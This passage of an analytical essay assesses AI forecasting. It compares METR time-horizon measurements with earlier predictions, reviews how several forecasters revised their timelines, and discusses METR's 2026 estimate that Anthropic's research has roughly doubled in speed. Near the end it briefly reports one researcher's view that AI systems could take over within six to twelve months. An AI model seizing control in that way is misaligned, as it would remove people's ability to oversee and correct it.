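| 89 days (models since 2024) | 128 hours | 85 hours |

Discounting the measurement lowers each forecast by a third, while discounting the trend, by using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest, lowers it by almost three-quarters. A forecaster who applied both discounts would have expected 23 hours, which is almost exactly the forecast Cotra had just abandoned.

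METR's task suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can say precisely how long the 50% horizon became. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter, so METR could measure it for longer. It was 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February and reached three hours in April. For the best models of the previous winter, the 50% horizon was seven to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio held, the 50% horizon passed 20 hours in April, and Cotra's January median forecast probably came true about eight months early.

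### Eighteen months of forecasts

Many other forecasters, like Cotra, underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what happened. Some were Todd's own, made for LEAP, a panel that collects predictions about AI. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public made forecasts that were furthest below the outcomes. AI experts did better but were also too low.

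| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
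| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecasts were higher than most, but one was still 62 points too low, partly because the test changed. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026. If no model had been getting credit for those problems, 94% on the corrected test corresponds to about 55% on the one Todd was forecasting, and the miss shrinks to 23 points. The forecast was too low even without the change, because a model had already scored 40% at the end of 2025, before the corrections. Todd also predicted 97% for 2030, a score that was probably out of reach on the old version however good the models became.

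Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two. Time horizons doubled every seven months at the older rate (3.3-fold growth a year) and roughly every four months at the newer one (eightfold). Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is about fivefold growth a year. If the faster growth lasted, a forecast made at the halfway rate would be too low by a factor of two after 18 months.

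The other reason is that Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, like a rise from 10% to 12%. On the kind of curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who makes this mistake will heavily discount early progress on a hard test without meaning to.

Forecasting midway between the slower and faster trends was a sensible response to the evidence of early 2025, when few models had come out on the faster trend. This minimises the expected error when the two trends seem equally likely, but the forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues. The many missed forecasts are also weaker evidence against discounting than they seem, because test scores, time horizons and AI revenue all depend on the same underlying progress. If that progress is faster than expected, forecasts of all three will be too low.

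Discounting did improve some forecasts. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Todd's own median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. Most forecasters also rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. People who doubted that better models would quickly transform the economy have been right so far, but doubts that the models would keep improving this fast have mostly been wrong.

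### After GPT-5

New results can also fall short of expectations. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and this might have raised time horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 2.3 hours.

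In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but cut the probability for 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days during 2025, but Greenblatt suspected that much of the gain was a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 and forecast a doubling every 170 days for the next two years.

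A reader asked why this was not an overreaction to a single model. Greenblatt had drawn on the whole year's releases, and GPT-5's time horizon was far short of eight hours. But the original estimate of that horizon was too low, and METR raised it to 3.6 hours in its January revision.

Starting from that revised value, the 170-day forecast did well for a while. It gives about 5.5 hours for late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and METR measured 5.3. For Opus 4.6 in February it gives about 7.5 hours, but METR published 12, which the newsletter Understanding AI noted was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, from two months earlier. METR's alternative calculations for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 9 hours, though, so this result did not clearly refute Greenblatt's forecast. The spring results were stronger evidence against it. At 170 days per doubling, the 80% horizon should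 have grown from 70 minutes in February to about an hour and a half in April, but one model reached three hours.

A forum commenter, tdko (2025), drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-5 in *tdko's shortform*. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while a curve from *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. The commenter called this strong evidence against the scenario's model, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. That forecast was right, as GPT-5.2 had an 80% horizon of only 55 minutes in December, but it was little evidence about the shape of the trend. The three hours reached in April suggest that horizons were about half a year behind the curve, which is a much smaller failure than GPT-5's result implied in August.

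### Reading a trend early

Readers of METR's revised data in early 2026 had to decide how much weight to give about two years of faster growth. One forum writer concluded in February that horizons were doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That estimate has held up. Newsroom America's account of METR's November update gave a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. The two estimates are based on many of the same models, so some agreement was likely.

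The same writer then expected the fast growth to end. Reinforcement learning had started as a small share of companies' computing budgets, so they could increase it very quickly for a while, but not once it made up a large share. The writer's best guess was a slowdown during 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. This discount is based on a specific mechanism, which makes it better than a vague feeling that the trend can't last. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities. It is too early to judge the prediction for 2027.

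Other early estimates were much less stable. Before METR published anything on Opus 4.6, another forum writer estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon from benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to eight earlier AI models. The result was far above the 7.9 hours the writer's followers had guessed, mainly because of one high score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The writer suspected that Anthropic had published its most flattering benchmarks, and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

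Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding that model changed the estimated difficulty of two tests and put Codex slightly ahead of Opus. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus and 6.5 for Codex, so if METR's ranking is right, the extra data moved the ranking in the wrong direction. The personal guess of 8.7 hours looks better, since it was below METR's headline figure but in line with several of its recalculations.

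Even a trend fitted to good measurements leaves the future wide open. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the analysis in which four growth curves fit METR's results about equally well, gives dates for when a model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a month or 125 years:

| Shape of the curve | One-month tasks (95% range) | 125-year tasks (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
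| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic, with steadily faster doublings | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either task length. The choice among the other three curves changes the forecast by ten months for one-month tasks and by two and a half years for the longest tasks. All the ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known. The analyst also tried to fit a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the date assumed beforehand.

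Forecasters therefore need a reason from outside the chart to discount the trend. This may be a mechanism, such as the limit on reinforcement learning, or direct evidence about how fast companies are improving their models.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR obtained evidence of that kind in the autumn of 2026, when its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

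The public part of the evidence is mainly an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
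| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

As with METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, the statistical interval doesn't account for choices that greatly affect the estimate. The estimate for all developers falls below that interval. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case the later rise looks steeper than it was and the 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

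METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published part. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about how to put it together.

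Anthropic's previous public statement was not literally false, but it was in effect an underestimate. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a forecaster could reasonably have taken to mean 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

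### How far the AI Futures Project moved

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, so its record shows how it reacts to new evidence. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. METR's new tasks and recent models had persuaded Kokotajlo that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to lower the 80% horizon he thought such a coder would need, from three years to one. He had therefore used Opus 4.6's result twice, as a data point in the trend and as a reason to lower the required horizon.

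In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had barely changed. Then METR's assessment appeared, and five days later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change in the dates for a later milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Now all of them expected it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

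They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its share is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even the most aggressive version of their model, from less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched 1.7, and the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

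There is a good argument for a move of this size. Simpler methods that assume no further acceleration also pointed to 2027 or soon after. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that the report, if taken at face value, shortens the wait in two ways, because AI is both closer to automating research and approaching that point faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecasts that Todd scored had mostly been too low because people waited for more proof that a faster trend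 was real. If people need an extra year to prepare, a forecast that is a year too late does more harm than one that is a year too early.

The argument for waiting rests mostly on doubts about how much of this evidence is new. The simpler methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, some of it reported by the company's own staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. METR's estimate covers one company, about one year and tasks with checkable answers, and it depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the pace did not otherwise change. Forecasters would then raise the starting point of their projections and keep the old growth rate. Greenblatt suspected a jump of this kind with o3 in 2025.

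If the overall pace for all developers is only 1.4 times what it was, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI is multiplying progress by about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so on this estimate METR's findings were barely a surprise.

The shrinkage formula gives a rough idea of how far to revise a forecast. Suppose a forecaster had expected AI to multiply progress by 1.2, with about a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, as in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is treated as a 95% interval, the new estimate of 1.7 gets a weight of 0.47, and the forecaster should now expect a factor of about 1.4. If the range is an 80% interval, the weight is 0.27 and the forecaster should expect a factor of 1.3.

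Both answers assume that the old expectation deserved its narrow range, but the record of the previous 18 months suggests that it did not. If the forecaster doubles the typical error in the expectation, the weights rise to 0.78 and 0.60, and the answers to about 1.6 and 1.5. The choice of how large an error to assume explains most of the disagreement between moving far and waiting. The AI Futures Project's filtered model treats the 1.7 as exact, which is hard to justify for a number that METR itself considered so uncertain. The group's final forecast does not depend on that model alone, and the group warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors. A large move towards earlier dates was right, and in my reading of this record no forecaster could defend keeping the old dates, but February 2027 deserves much less confidence than the direction of the change.

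Forecasters who had expected something like METR's result had little reason to change their forecasts. Mowshowitz made only minor changes, having already made the major ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how differently others responded: the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Many people remained sceptical.

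More data will distinguish between the possibilities only slowly. In six months, a company moving at 1.9 times the old pace makes the progress that used to take a little over 11 months, and one moving at 1.4 times makes about eight and a half months' worth. That three-month gap is about the interval between two major releases, so one unusually good or bad model could hide it. Scores for other developers' unreleased models would help sooner, since they would show whether only Anthropic has sped up.
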